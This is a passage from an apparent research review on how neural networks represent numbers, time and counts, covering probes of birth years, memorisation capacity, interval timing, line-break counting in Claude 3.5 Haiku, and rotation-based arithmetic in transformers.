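A model's answer can be much more precise than a probe's. In Heinzerling and Inui's experiment, the probe's targets were the model's own answers, so a perfect probe would have reproduced each one. An R² of 0.91 means that the standard deviation of the probe's errors was √(1 − 0.91) = 0.3 times that of the answers. If the answers had a standard deviation of 100 years, the probe's typical error would have been about 30 years. Yet the model gave Popper's birth year exactly, so it must have had information that the probe did not extract.

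The same comparison is not possible for Barenholtz's median error of 95 years, because he did not ask Llama 2 for the death years. Many of the historical figures are obscure, and the model may not have learned when they died.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, give better evidence that weights can supply exact years. They trained transformers with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, mostly weights, on biographies of invented people. A program drew each birth date at random from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, so the networks could not have guessed a person's era from the name. Networks large enough for the number of people learned their attributes almost perfectly and, after further training on questions and answers, could also answer questions about them. However, the text was artificial and presented every fact 1,000 times.

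A network might store a year it recalls from training as a magnitude on a fine scale. Its wrong answers should then usually be close to the right year, and gradually shifting the stored value should move its answer from 1902 to 1903 and then to 1904. If the network instead stores four separate digits, errors of exactly 10 or 100 years should be common, as errors of 10 or 100 were in the sums that Levy and Geva studied, and researchers should be able to change one digit without changing the others. A third possibility is that the network combines a rough date with separate associations between the name it is asked about and each digit. A linear probe could then find only the rough date even though the model gives the exact year.

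The existing experiments do not show which of these possibilities is correct. When the activations were artificially shifted, the model's answer for Popper's birth year jumped from 1902 to 1929. This does not look like movement along a fine scale, but such a large shift may produce activations that the later layers cannot process properly. Modell counted any answer within two years as a success, so his score does not show whether 1974 can be told apart from 1975. Barenholtz found a correlation of only 0.02 between predicted and true death years within decades. But a probe fitted to nearly 2,800 years is unlikely to pick up the last digit, because it accounts for roughly 0.004% of the variance.

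A better test would fit a circular probe to the last digit alone, using people whose birth years the model states correctly, and then try it on other people. Invented biographies would suit this test because nothing else about a person would predict the digit. If the probe did clearly better than 10%, the model would encode last digits the same way across people. Moving the digit to the opposite side of its circle should then change the model's answer from 1902 to 1907. If the probe failed at the name, the digits might still appear later, at the tokens where the model writes its answer.

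### How many weights a year takes

Allen-Zhu and Li also measured how much information their networks could store. A year chosen at random from 200 takes log₂(200) = 7.6 bits to specify. If the network gives the right year a probability p, then −log₂(p) bits are still missing, and it has learned

log₂(200) + log₂(p)

If a network gives each of 200 possible years the same probability, it has learned zero bits about the right year. If it has narrowed the year down to the right decade and gives each of those ten years the same probability, it has learned 4.3 bits. If it is certain of the right year, it has learned all 7.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up these amounts for all the names and attributes and divided the total by the number of parameters. The best networks stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

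Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences instead of facts. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no general rule could help a network predict it. They measured memorised information as the number of bits saved by using the trained network to encode the sequences. As they added more sequences, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for transformers trained on random labels, so the figure depends on the task and set-up.

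| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Parameters per birth year |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random tokens | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 7.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.78 | 9.7 |

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, enough for 1.8 billion such years if it stored only the years, without the names. These figures are averages over a whole network, so they do not imply that 1902 is stored in four weights that someone could find. The stored information also does not depend on very precise weights. Allen-Zhu and Li could round each weight to 8 bits without reducing capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues found that training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised capacity only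 from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

The measurements do not show whether a network stores a year as a magnitude or as digits. Four arbitrary digits would take 13.3 bits, but a network that has learned which 200 years are possible needs 7.6 bits for either form. If other facts about the person indicate the decade, picking the exact year within it takes 3.3 bits.

Models trained on ordinary text probably store fewer facts than these figures suggest. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their networks' capacity for facts seen 100 times in training fell by a factor of 20 when seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

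## How trained networks track elapsed time and running counts

The time since a signal and the number of characters so far in a line of text change at every step, so a network has to keep updating them to track them, unlike a fixed quantity such as Karl Popper's birth year. The main evidence on timing comes from small networks that researchers trained for the purpose and described in 2019 and 2020. The best evidence on counting comes from a 2025 study of a commercial language model.

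In *The Neural Basis of Timing*, Paton and Buonomano (2018) distinguish reproducing an interval from producing one. In a reproduction task, a person or animal experiences an interval and then copies it. In a production task, there is no recent example to copy, as when an animal blinks just before an expected puff of air.

This distinction also helps show where a trained network stores an interval. Since the weights do not change after training, a network that holds a different interval on each trial must store it in its activations. If a network times an interval that nothing in the current trial specifies, the interval must come from its weights.

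### Measuring, holding and reproducing an interval

Bi and Zhou (2020), in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, trained recurrent networks on a reproduction task. Each network had 256 units and took one step every 20 milliseconds, with the activations at each step feeding into the next:

x(t) = W r(t − 1) + input(t) + b + noise

r(t) = log(1 + exp(x(t)))

Here r(t) is the list of activations at step t, W contains the weights between the units, and b contains their biases.

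On each trial, the network received two short pulses separated by an interval T of 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. A go signal followed after a delay of 0.6 to 1.6 seconds, and the network had to switch on its output T seconds after that signal. Bi and Zhou drew both the interval and the delay at random and stopped training once the average error fell below about 2.5%, or 30 milliseconds for an interval of 1.2 seconds.

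After the first pulse, the activations went through almost the same series of states on every trial. These states form a path through a space with one dimension for each of the 256 activations, and the network's position on the path when the second pulse arrives gives the interval. This works only if the network always starts from nearly the same state. Bi and Zhou relate this to the finding that people judge the interval between two sounds less well if a distracting sound comes shortly before the first.

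During the delay, the activations changed more and more slowly. The states for neighbouring intervals stayed about as far apart as they had been when the delay began. If they had merged, the network could no longer have distinguished 900 milliseconds from 1,000. By the end of the delay, the states for different intervals lay close to a straight line. A single direction accounted for 90% of the variation between them, and the position along it rose evenly with the interval, so a linear probe could read the interval from that position.

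After the go signal, the activations followed a path of similar shape for every interval, but moved along it more slowly for longer ones. In the part of the activity that showed this stretching in time most clearly, speed was inversely proportional to the interval, so the activations moved half as fast for 1,200 milliseconds as for 600. This part made up about 40% of the variation. Another part did not stretch, and its average level changed linearly with the interval. This second part might set the speed, but observing the activity cannot establish that.

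Bi and Zhou also trained networks to judge which of two intervals was longer. These networks measured and held the first interval in the same way. During the second interval, the activations reached a critical point once the first interval's length had passed, and the network's answer depended on whether they had gone beyond it. Networks can therefore use a held interval for a comparison as well as for a timed response. However, the experiment did not test whether a single network can use one held value for both, which Gallistel expects of a memory for quantities.

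Bi and Zhou also tested whether time has the same code in different situations. In another task, they varied the location of the first pulse, and the network had to reproduce both the location and the interval. They recorded the activations at known times on trials with one location, and found the direction along which these varied most. Their decoder measured how far along this direction new activations lay, and chose the known time with the closest position. It did better than chance on trials with other locations. The direction for location was nearly perpendicular to the direction for time, which limited how much a change of location could disturb the reading.

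### An agent that keeps time without a memory

Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, gave a similar task to agents that learned by trial and error which actions brought a reward. An agent saw a "Ready" cue and then a "Set" cue on a screen, and had to wait as long as the time between the cues before moving its gaze to a target. The intervals ran from 10 to 100 frames, or 0.17 to 1.67 seconds.

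One agent, with a recurrent network (an LSTM with 128 units), learned to reproduce the intervals almost perfectly. It also did well on intervals that were not in its training data, including some outside the trained range, so it had not just memorised a response for each of the ten training intervals. Deverett and colleagues summarised the activity of the network's units by the direction in which it varied most. Activity along this direction rose steadily from the Ready cue to the Set cue, then fell back to its starting level over the same length of time.

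The other agent had a feedforward network, which carries nothing over from one step to the next. It learned more slowly and was less accurate, but it too reproduced the intervals fairly well. Recordings show that it did this by moving its gaze along a fixed path after the Ready cue. When the Set cue appeared, its gaze left that path and followed another one to the target. The longer the interval, the farther its gaze had travelled before the Set cue, and the longer it then took to reach the target.

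Suppose the gaze moves one step to the right on each frame. If the Set cue comes after 30 frames, the gaze is 30 steps to the right, and the agent can reproduce the interval by taking a route to the target that lasts 30 frames. It doesn't have to remember the number, because its view of the screen shows where it is looking, and it learned in training which way to move from there. However, the outward and return routes must not share any position, because an agent without memory could not distinguish measuring the interval from reproducing it at that position.

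The feedforward agent kept its record of the interval in the direction of its gaze, outside its network, so correct timing is not enough to show that a network holds an interval internally. A successful probe would not be enough either, because the activity of the agent's units also varied with the interval as they responded to the current view, which depended on the elapsed time. A better test would be to move the agent's gaze partway through the interval. The feedforward agent's response should then shift, while an agent that relied on an internal clock should still respond at the right time.

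Rats may use a similar method. Deverett and colleagues mention a study in which rats that had to time an interval developed fixed sequences of movements that filled it.

In a further experiment, Deverett and colleagues fixed one agent's LSTM at random weights and trained only the rest of the agent. It learned the task as well as the agent with a trained LSTM. Activity in a random recurrent network can evidently change with time in a repeatable way, and later layers can learn to respond to the right state. So even if a probe finds elapsed time in a recurrent network, the recurrent weights may not have been trained to track it.

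### Intervals that training fixes in the weights

Bi and Zhou also trained networks on tasks that did not require timing. In one, the network had to remember a location until a cue arrived. Elapsed time accounted for more of the variation in the network's activity when the delay was always 1.2 seconds than when it varied between 0.8 and 1.6 seconds.

They then added connections that let the network make its input units more sensitive, and penalised the use of these connections during training. The trained network kept the signal on these connections weak for most of the delay and strengthened it shortly before the cue was due. Nothing in the trial indicated how long the delay would be, so this timing must have come from the weights.

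Even so, no single weight has to equal 1.2 seconds. The weights determine the path that the activations follow and the point on that path where the signal grows stronger. The activations encode the elapsed time, and the learned delay is a property of many weights together.

Rivest and Bengio (2011), in *Adaptive Drift-Diffusion Process to Learn Time Intervals*, designed a model that does keep the interval in a single weight, with a simpler formula than that of Veliz-Cuba and colleagues. While a stimulus is present, a unit's activation φ rises at a rate equal to the weight w:

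φ = w × t

The model predicts the event when φ reaches 1, so the correct weight for an interval I is w = 1/I. If the event comes early, the learning rule divides w by the value that φ has reached. With a weight of 0.05, for example, the model predicts the event after 20 seconds. If it comes after 10, φ is 0.5 and the new weight is 0.1, the correct weight for a 10-second interval. If the event is late, φ stays at 1 and the weight keeps falling as 1/t until the event happens.

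A single trial can therefore correct the weight fully. Rivest and Bengio applied only a tenth of each correction in their simulations, and the model still learned intervals from 1 to 360 seconds in fewer than 20 trials. Dividing by the weight also gives the elapsed time, φ/w, and the time remaining, (1 − φ)/w. The designers chose this code, as with Veliz-Cuba and colleagues' network, and ordinary training might not produce it.

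### Ramps, sequences and population paths

Rivest and Bengio's unit uses a *ramp*, a code in which activity rises or falls steadily and triggers a response when it crosses a threshold. In a *sequence*, different units become active one after another, and the active unit indicates the elapsed time. Paton and Buonomano use the term *population clock* for the more general case, in which the changing pattern of activity across many units indicates the elapsed time. A sequence is a simple population clock, and Bi and Zhou's path through 256 activations is a more complex one.

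A ramp needs only one unit, and its speed can change to fit a new interval, but noise in that unit directly shifts the response. A sequence needs many units to cover a long interval finely, but a later layer can easily trigger an action at a particular moment by responding to the unit that is active then.

A linear probe can read elapsed time from either a ramp or a sequence, so it can't show which one a network uses. On a ramp, the probe multiplies the activation by a constant. On a sequence, it can weight each unit by the time at which that unit is active. If the unit for 300 milliseconds has an activation of 1 and all the others have 0, the weighted sum is 300. Researchers therefore have to look at individual units as well. In Bi and Zhou's networks, the units reached their peak activity one after another, and connections from earlier units to later ones were on average stronger than those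 in the other direction. During the delay, when the network had to hold the interval, most units' activity instead increased or decreased with the interval's length.

The steady rise and fall in Deverett and colleagues' recurrent agent is a summary of 128 units. It looks like a ramp, but a sequence of units, each with a broad peak, could produce a similar summary.

### How error grows with duration

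When people and animals time intervals, the standard deviation of their responses typically grows in proportion to the interval. This is the *scalar property*, or Weber's law for timing. If responses to a 10-second interval have a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, responses to a 20-second interval should have one of about 3 seconds. Paton and Buonomano describe the property as robust but limited to certain ranges, because the ratio of error to duration can differ between intervals of a few hundred milliseconds, a few seconds and tens of seconds.

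A clock does not automatically have the scalar property. If it counts ticks whose lengths vary independently, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the interval, so it doubles when the interval is four times as long. In Rivest and Bengio's ramp, the standard deviation grows too fast instead. With small random noise of a fixed size c, the standard deviation of the response time for an interval I is about c × I^1.5, so it is eight times as large when the interval is four times as long. This is because a slower ramp collects more noise and each disturbance shifts the response by more. To obtain the scalar property, Rivest and Bengio assumed that the variance of the noise is proportional to the weight.

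The trained agent without memory came fairly close to the scalar property, under which the standard deviation of responses is proportional to the interval T. Its standard deviation fitted a constant plus a term proportional to T^0.7, which grows fivefold, rather than tenfold, when the interval is ten times as long. The recurrent agent was much more accurate, and its responses varied less. Trained networks can therefore come close to the scalar property, but they can also keep time without it.

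Bi and Zhou's networks made a different kind of error, producing intervals that were too long when T was near 0.4 seconds and too short when it was near 1.4 seconds, the two ends of the training range. Because of this bias, Bi and Zhou analysed only intervals from 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. They also turned off the noise for most of their analyses, which removes much of the trial-to-trial variation that the scalar property describes.

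Deverett and colleagues found the same kind of bias in their feedforward agent, and it also occurs in people and monkeys. They fitted a model in which the response combines a noisy measurement of the current interval with knowledge, learned in training, of which intervals are likely. If a measurement of 1.6 seconds is uncertain and few intervals are longer than that, the best guess is somewhat less than 1.6. The model approximately fitted the agent's responses, though other settings of such models can often fit the same data equally well.

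### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line

Many texts have a fixed line width, and a language model that continues one has to predict where each line ends. This is difficult because the model receives tokens without their lengths in characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, predicts these line breaks. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model gave a high probability to line breaks in the right places at every width.

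In one example, the lines are about 50 characters wide, and the last line has reached 42. The word "tin" would fit, because the space and the word would bring the line to 46. The word "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line, and it gave a new line a probability of 0.79.

A linear probe of the activations after an early layer recovered the number of characters in the line with an R² of 0.985. Logistic probes, with one class for each count from 1 to 150, had a root mean squared error of 5 characters. These scores roughly agree, because an R² of 0.985 corresponds to a typical error of about 5.3 if counts are spread evenly over that range. An error of this size would often put a line break after the wrong word, so the model's later layers may have a more precise estimate, at least near the end of a line.

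Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count and found that, despite the high R², the 150 averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while the activations stay about the same size, whereas a straight line would need very large activations at one end to keep 150 values distinguishable. The team also found ten features (patterns of activation that a separate network had learned to detect), each active over its own range of counts. The ranges were wider for larger counts, similar to how animals time longer intervals less precisely.

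To determine whether a word fits, the model compares the count with the line width, which it stores in the activations at the line-break tokens. *Attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that transfer information between tokens, make this comparison. A head multiplies the current token's activations by one table of weights and each earlier token's activations by another, then takes more information from the earlier tokens whose results point in a similar direction to the current token's.

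A circle gives a simplified picture of this comparison. Suppose the count i is at the angle a × i and the width k is at the angle a × k, and that the head turns the count by a further angle a × d. The similarity between them is then

cos(a(k − i − d))

This is greatest when k − i = d, so the head responds most strongly when d characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored each number as a single value, the head could only multiply them. A count of 42 in a line of 50 and a count of 30 in a line of 70 would both give 2,100, although 8 characters remain in the first line and 40 in the second.

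The real heads work much like this. Before the head's weights act on them, the directions for counts and widths have a similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means they are the same. Afterwards, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. A single head's output is ambiguous because it may be the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17, but several heads with different values of d together cover the range.

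Last, the model compares the number of characters remaining with the length of the word it is about to write. In the late layers, these two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that do not. When Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text, it scored a randomly chosen position with a line break higher than a randomly chosen position without one in 91% of cases.

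They also altered the activations to check that the model uses the count. When they removed the dimensions that encode it, the model's predictions became much worse where a line break was due but hardly changed elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average activations for the true count and added those for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they altered only the six dimensions. A similar replacement for the number of characters remaining also worked. This is strong evidence that the model uses both quantities, although they tested the replacements in detail on only one example.

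The model computes the running count from the text, so the count is not stored in the sense defined earlier, though the token lengths are, because the model has to learn them in training. In the first layer, several attention heads estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Suppose one head attends only to the line break for the first 5 tokens and can look back over 10 tokens after that. While it attends to the line break, it contributes an estimate of about 20 characters. Once the line break is out of its reach, at least 15 tokens have passed, and it contributes about 60. Adding the outputs of five heads with different ranges gives an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers give 0.97.

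This method failed when Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line. In listings of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place where a count might need to start again. Some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the next line break correctly. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly ones common in code. The count therefore depends on cues that usually show where a line begins, and is not a general-purpose character counter.

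### Line counts in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), a company research post, repeated part of this work on models with public weights. The researchers wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and fitted a linear probe at each layer. The table gives the R² at the best layer, the error that R² would imply if counts were evenly spread from 0 to 149, and how often the models predicted a line break where one was due.

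| Model | R² | Typical error of the probe | Line breaks predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.87 | 16 characters | 78% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.85 | 17 characters | 63% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.74 | 22 characters | 36% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.72 | 23 characters | 64% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.49 | 31 characters | 64% to 75% across Gemma 3 models |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 35 characters | 12% to 20% across GPT-2 models |

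The probe's accuracy does not closely follow how well the models predict line breaks. Pythia 410M predicted far more line breaks than Pythia 160M, although the probe's R² was about the same for both, and the Gemma 3 models did well although the probe did badly on one of them. One reason may be that linear probes read circular codes poorly. In Gemma 2, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, the average activations turned about once around a circle over the length of the line, so the errors in the table may reflect the probe's limits more than how precisely the models count.

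The largest GPT-2 predicted 20% of the line breaks and the smaller Pythia 410M predicted 64%, so size alone does not explain the differences between models. T-Tech attributes this gap mainly to how much text with fixed line widths was in each model's training data.

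## Whether networks learn exact relations in arithmetic and physics

A *relation* is a rule that links one quantity to another, such as that a length in centimetres is 2.54 times the length in inches. Suppose a network learns to convert lengths from 1 to 100 inches. It might memorise 100 answers, fit a flexible curve through them, or multiply by 2.54, and within that range its answers could be the same in all three cases. Researchers can tell these apart by trying 250 inches, which only the multiplying network should reliably get right. They can also check whether the network uses the same 2.54 for a different task, such as converting centimetres back to inches. If they can find the number inside the network, they can change it to 2.60, and every answer should rise by 2.4%. The studies below each apply one or two of these tests.

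### Addition as rotation in a small transformer

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113, where 60 + 70 gives 17. The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It first memorised the training pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Addition modulo 113 uses only the numbers 0 to 112, so testing on unseen pairs is the closest thing to testing outside the training range.

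The network's embeddings place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The next layers combine the positions of the two inputs by the angle-addition formulas:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer then computes a weighted sum of these values for each possible answer c, as a logistic probe does for digits on a circle:

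score of c = cos(w(a + b − c))

This is greatest when c equals a + b, apart from whole turns of the circle.

A clock face with 12 hours, 30 degrees apart, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. To add 9 and 5, start from their angles, 270 and 150 degrees. The formulas give:

cosine of the sum = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sine of the sum = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

These coordinates mark the point at 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock, and 2 is the remainder when 14 is divided by 12. The answer 2 scores 1, while 1 and 3 each score 0.866.

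With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network instead uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6, because a wrong answer near the right one on some circles is far from it on others. The answer can therefore be exact even if each position is slightly off, as in the earlier example with two circles.

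Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's error much larger, while removing all the other frequencies reduced it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the network's 512 middle-layer units with formulas made of sines and cosines did not change its accuracy. These results are strong evidence that the network uses rotation to compute the answer.

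The network started to form these circles after about 1,400 passes, while it was still relying on memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose only later, after a penalty on large weights had removed much of what the network had memorised. A network can therefore contain an exact rule for some time before it answers unseen examples correctly.

Training can also find solutions other than rotation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

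Multiplication modulo a prime seemed to need a less orderly method, because earlier analyses found waves of every frequency in networks that had learned it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that these analyses used the wrong coordinates. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 starting from 3⁰ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, their product is 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6. Multiplying directly gives 20, which also leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. When the numbers are arranged by power, only a few frequencies remain, and the network's method is addition on a circle. A probe designed for the usual order of the numbers could miss this relation even though the network had learned it.

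### Rotation in pretrained language models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found evidence of rotation in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, even though training on ordinary text puts much less pressure on a model to learn one neat method of addition. On all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

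They describe the activations for a number a by a formula with nine components:

helix(a) = C × [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a table of weights fitted to the activations. The whole shape is called a helix because, with only one circle, the points would form a coil, moving steadily along a line as they go round.

For 36 + 59, the circle of period 10 places the two numbers at 216 and 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle of period 100, 129.6 and 212.4 degrees add up to 342, the position of 95. Carrying the 1 takes no separate step, because each circle adds the full numbers rather than working digit by digit. Larger sums still need the linear component, since 95 and 195 have the same position on all four circles.

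In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the final token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum. Later layers convert this helix into scores for possible answers.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activations at that number with those for the right one, which raised the score of the right answer. They then repeated the replacement with the helix formula's approximation to the right activations and, for comparison, with an approximation based on the nine directions in which the activations varied most. The table gives the rise in each case as a percentage of the rise with the actual activations, using the best layer for each method.

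| Task | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% |
| a divided by 5, ignoring the remainder | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 85% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 102% |
| solve x − a = 0 for x | 68% | 71% |

GPT-J therefore uses the same representation for several tasks, as one would expect if it stored numbers in a reusable form. But for division, multiplication and the equation, the helix omits information that the model uses. The helix also may not extend beyond the tested range, because the main direction of variation in GPT-J's activations has a sharp break at 100.

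Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step where GPT-J multiplies the sines and cosines. They infer the multiplication from the input helices and the output helix. Another method could produce the same result, such as the one they cite in small networks, which first compute the cosine of half the sum's angle and then convert it to the cosine of the full angle. In Llama, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect on the answer, so that model may use other methods as well.

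Like Levy and Geva, they suggest that representing numbers on a single scale would require too much precision. A line fitted to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 had an R² of 0.997 but a typical error of about 1.6 per number. For sums below 100, adding positions on the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80%of the time.

GPT-J's mistakes also fit a periodic code. Among its wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% exactly 10 too high, which resembles the pattern that Levy and Geva found in longer sums. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which is evidence against a failure to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the errors to the final layers, where the scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so an answer that is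 off by 10 scores nearly as high as the right one. The scores also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which explains why errors of −10 are more common.

### Two paths for 36 + 59

In a 2025 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers traced the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features like those in the line-break study and estimated how strongly each contributed to later features.

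One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the rough estimate and the exact last digit together give the exact answer.

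The last-digit path works like a memorised table of one-digit sums. Such a table has only 55 entries if the order of the two digits is ignored, and it can be exact without any formula. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the traced features showed no such procedure.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 also appears outside arithmetic problems. In one case, the model had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit matches that of 9 + 9 = 18. In another example, (4 + 5) × 3, the model used the 9 from the first step to reach 27.

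These experiments are good evidence that Claude uses one stored relation in several settings. But they cover individual examples, so they don't measure what share of Claude's additions depends on these two paths.

### Many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion after studying how Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3 add, subtract, multiply and divide. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules, rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers.

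The main example is 226 − 68 in Llama 3 8B. One unit becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose another unit raises the scores of numbers ending in 8. Together, the two units would give 158, 168 and 178 the highest scores. A third unit that raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 165 would then put 158 ahead. No single unit determines the answer, but the correct number can still get the highest combined score.

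For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues examined the 200 most important units in each of 16 layers. They matched 91% of these units to at least one rule, such as a range of results or a particular remainder. A unit matched a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule predicted, so a match could be imperfect.

They then switched off all the units for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, while accuracy on other problems fell less. Switching off units from several of the rules that applied to a problem had a much larger effect. In Pythia, switching off 25 such units per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, both at the end of training and at earlier stages.

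The problems that Llama got wrong had, on average, slightly more units whose rules covered the problem than those it got right, but together these units gave less support to the right answer. Either some units failed to respond to problems their rule should cover, or their outputs favoured the right number too weakly.

### Whether these accounts conflict

The same unit can look like part of a rotation or like a partial rule. Suppose a unit computes the cosine of the angle between a sum and the number 5 on the circle of period 10, subtracts 0.9, and outputs the result only if it is positive. The cosine is 1 for sums ending in 5 and at most about 0.81 for all other sums. The unit therefore responds only to sums ending in 5, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a rule about the last digit. On the circle of period 100, a similar unit centred on 65 would respond to sums from 58 to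 72 and from 158 to 172, so it would look like a rule about ranges.

Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features matter but think they are only part of the mechanism. The accounts differ on whether the model first builds a single representation of the sum that later units all use. If it does, changing that representation from 95 to 96 should change the result of every later rule and make the answer 96. If each rule instead works from the two original numbers, there is no single representation of the sum to change.

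Good evidence supports a shared representation in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations at the final token with the nine-component helix for the sum, and in some layers this restored the right answer better than 27 general-purpose directions did. The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, which closely resembles the model that Nikankin and colleagues studied most, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between models.

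The percentages in these studies measure different things, so they cannot be used to decide which account explains more. The 95% for Nanda's network refers to output scores, while Nikankin's 91% is the share of units that fit a category. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to about 1% of the units with fitted formulas and kept the other units at their average values. This gave about 75% of the performance they got with the actual inputs to the same units, so the formulas miss about a quarter of what these units contribute. GPT-J also gets a fifth of the sums wrong, so its addition is not exact even for numbers from 0 to 99.

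### A transformer that predicts an oscillator

In physics, a relation often contains a parameter that a network has to infer from data. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) began with the relation y = wx. They gave small transformers a series of (x, y) pairs with the same w, then had them predict y for a new x.

A right answer does not prove that the network has worked out w. From x₁, y₁ and x₂, it could compute w = y₁/x₁ and multiply by x₂, or it could compute x₂/x₁ and multiply by y₁. Only the former method involves w. Kantamneni and colleagues call such a quantity an *intermediate*, and they give four criteria for saying that a network uses the method it belongs to:

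1. A probe can recover the intermediate from the activations.
2. Networks that encode the intermediate better also make better predictions.
3. The intermediate accounts for almost all the variation in some layer's activations.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

The last criterion was the hardest to meet. When researchers tried to set w to 0.5 in 25 networks of different sizes, the answers changed as intended in four, partly in five and not properly in the other 16.

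They then applied the criteria to the *simple harmonic oscillator*, of which a weight on a spring is the usual example. Its position x obeys the equation

ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0

where ẋ is the velocity, ẍ is the acceleration, γ measures how quickly friction damps the motion, and ω₀ sets how fast the weight swings. Most of the study concerns motion without damping, where γ is 0. The transformers received positions and velocities at regular intervals of length Δt and had to predict the next pair. They did not receive ω₀ or Δt.

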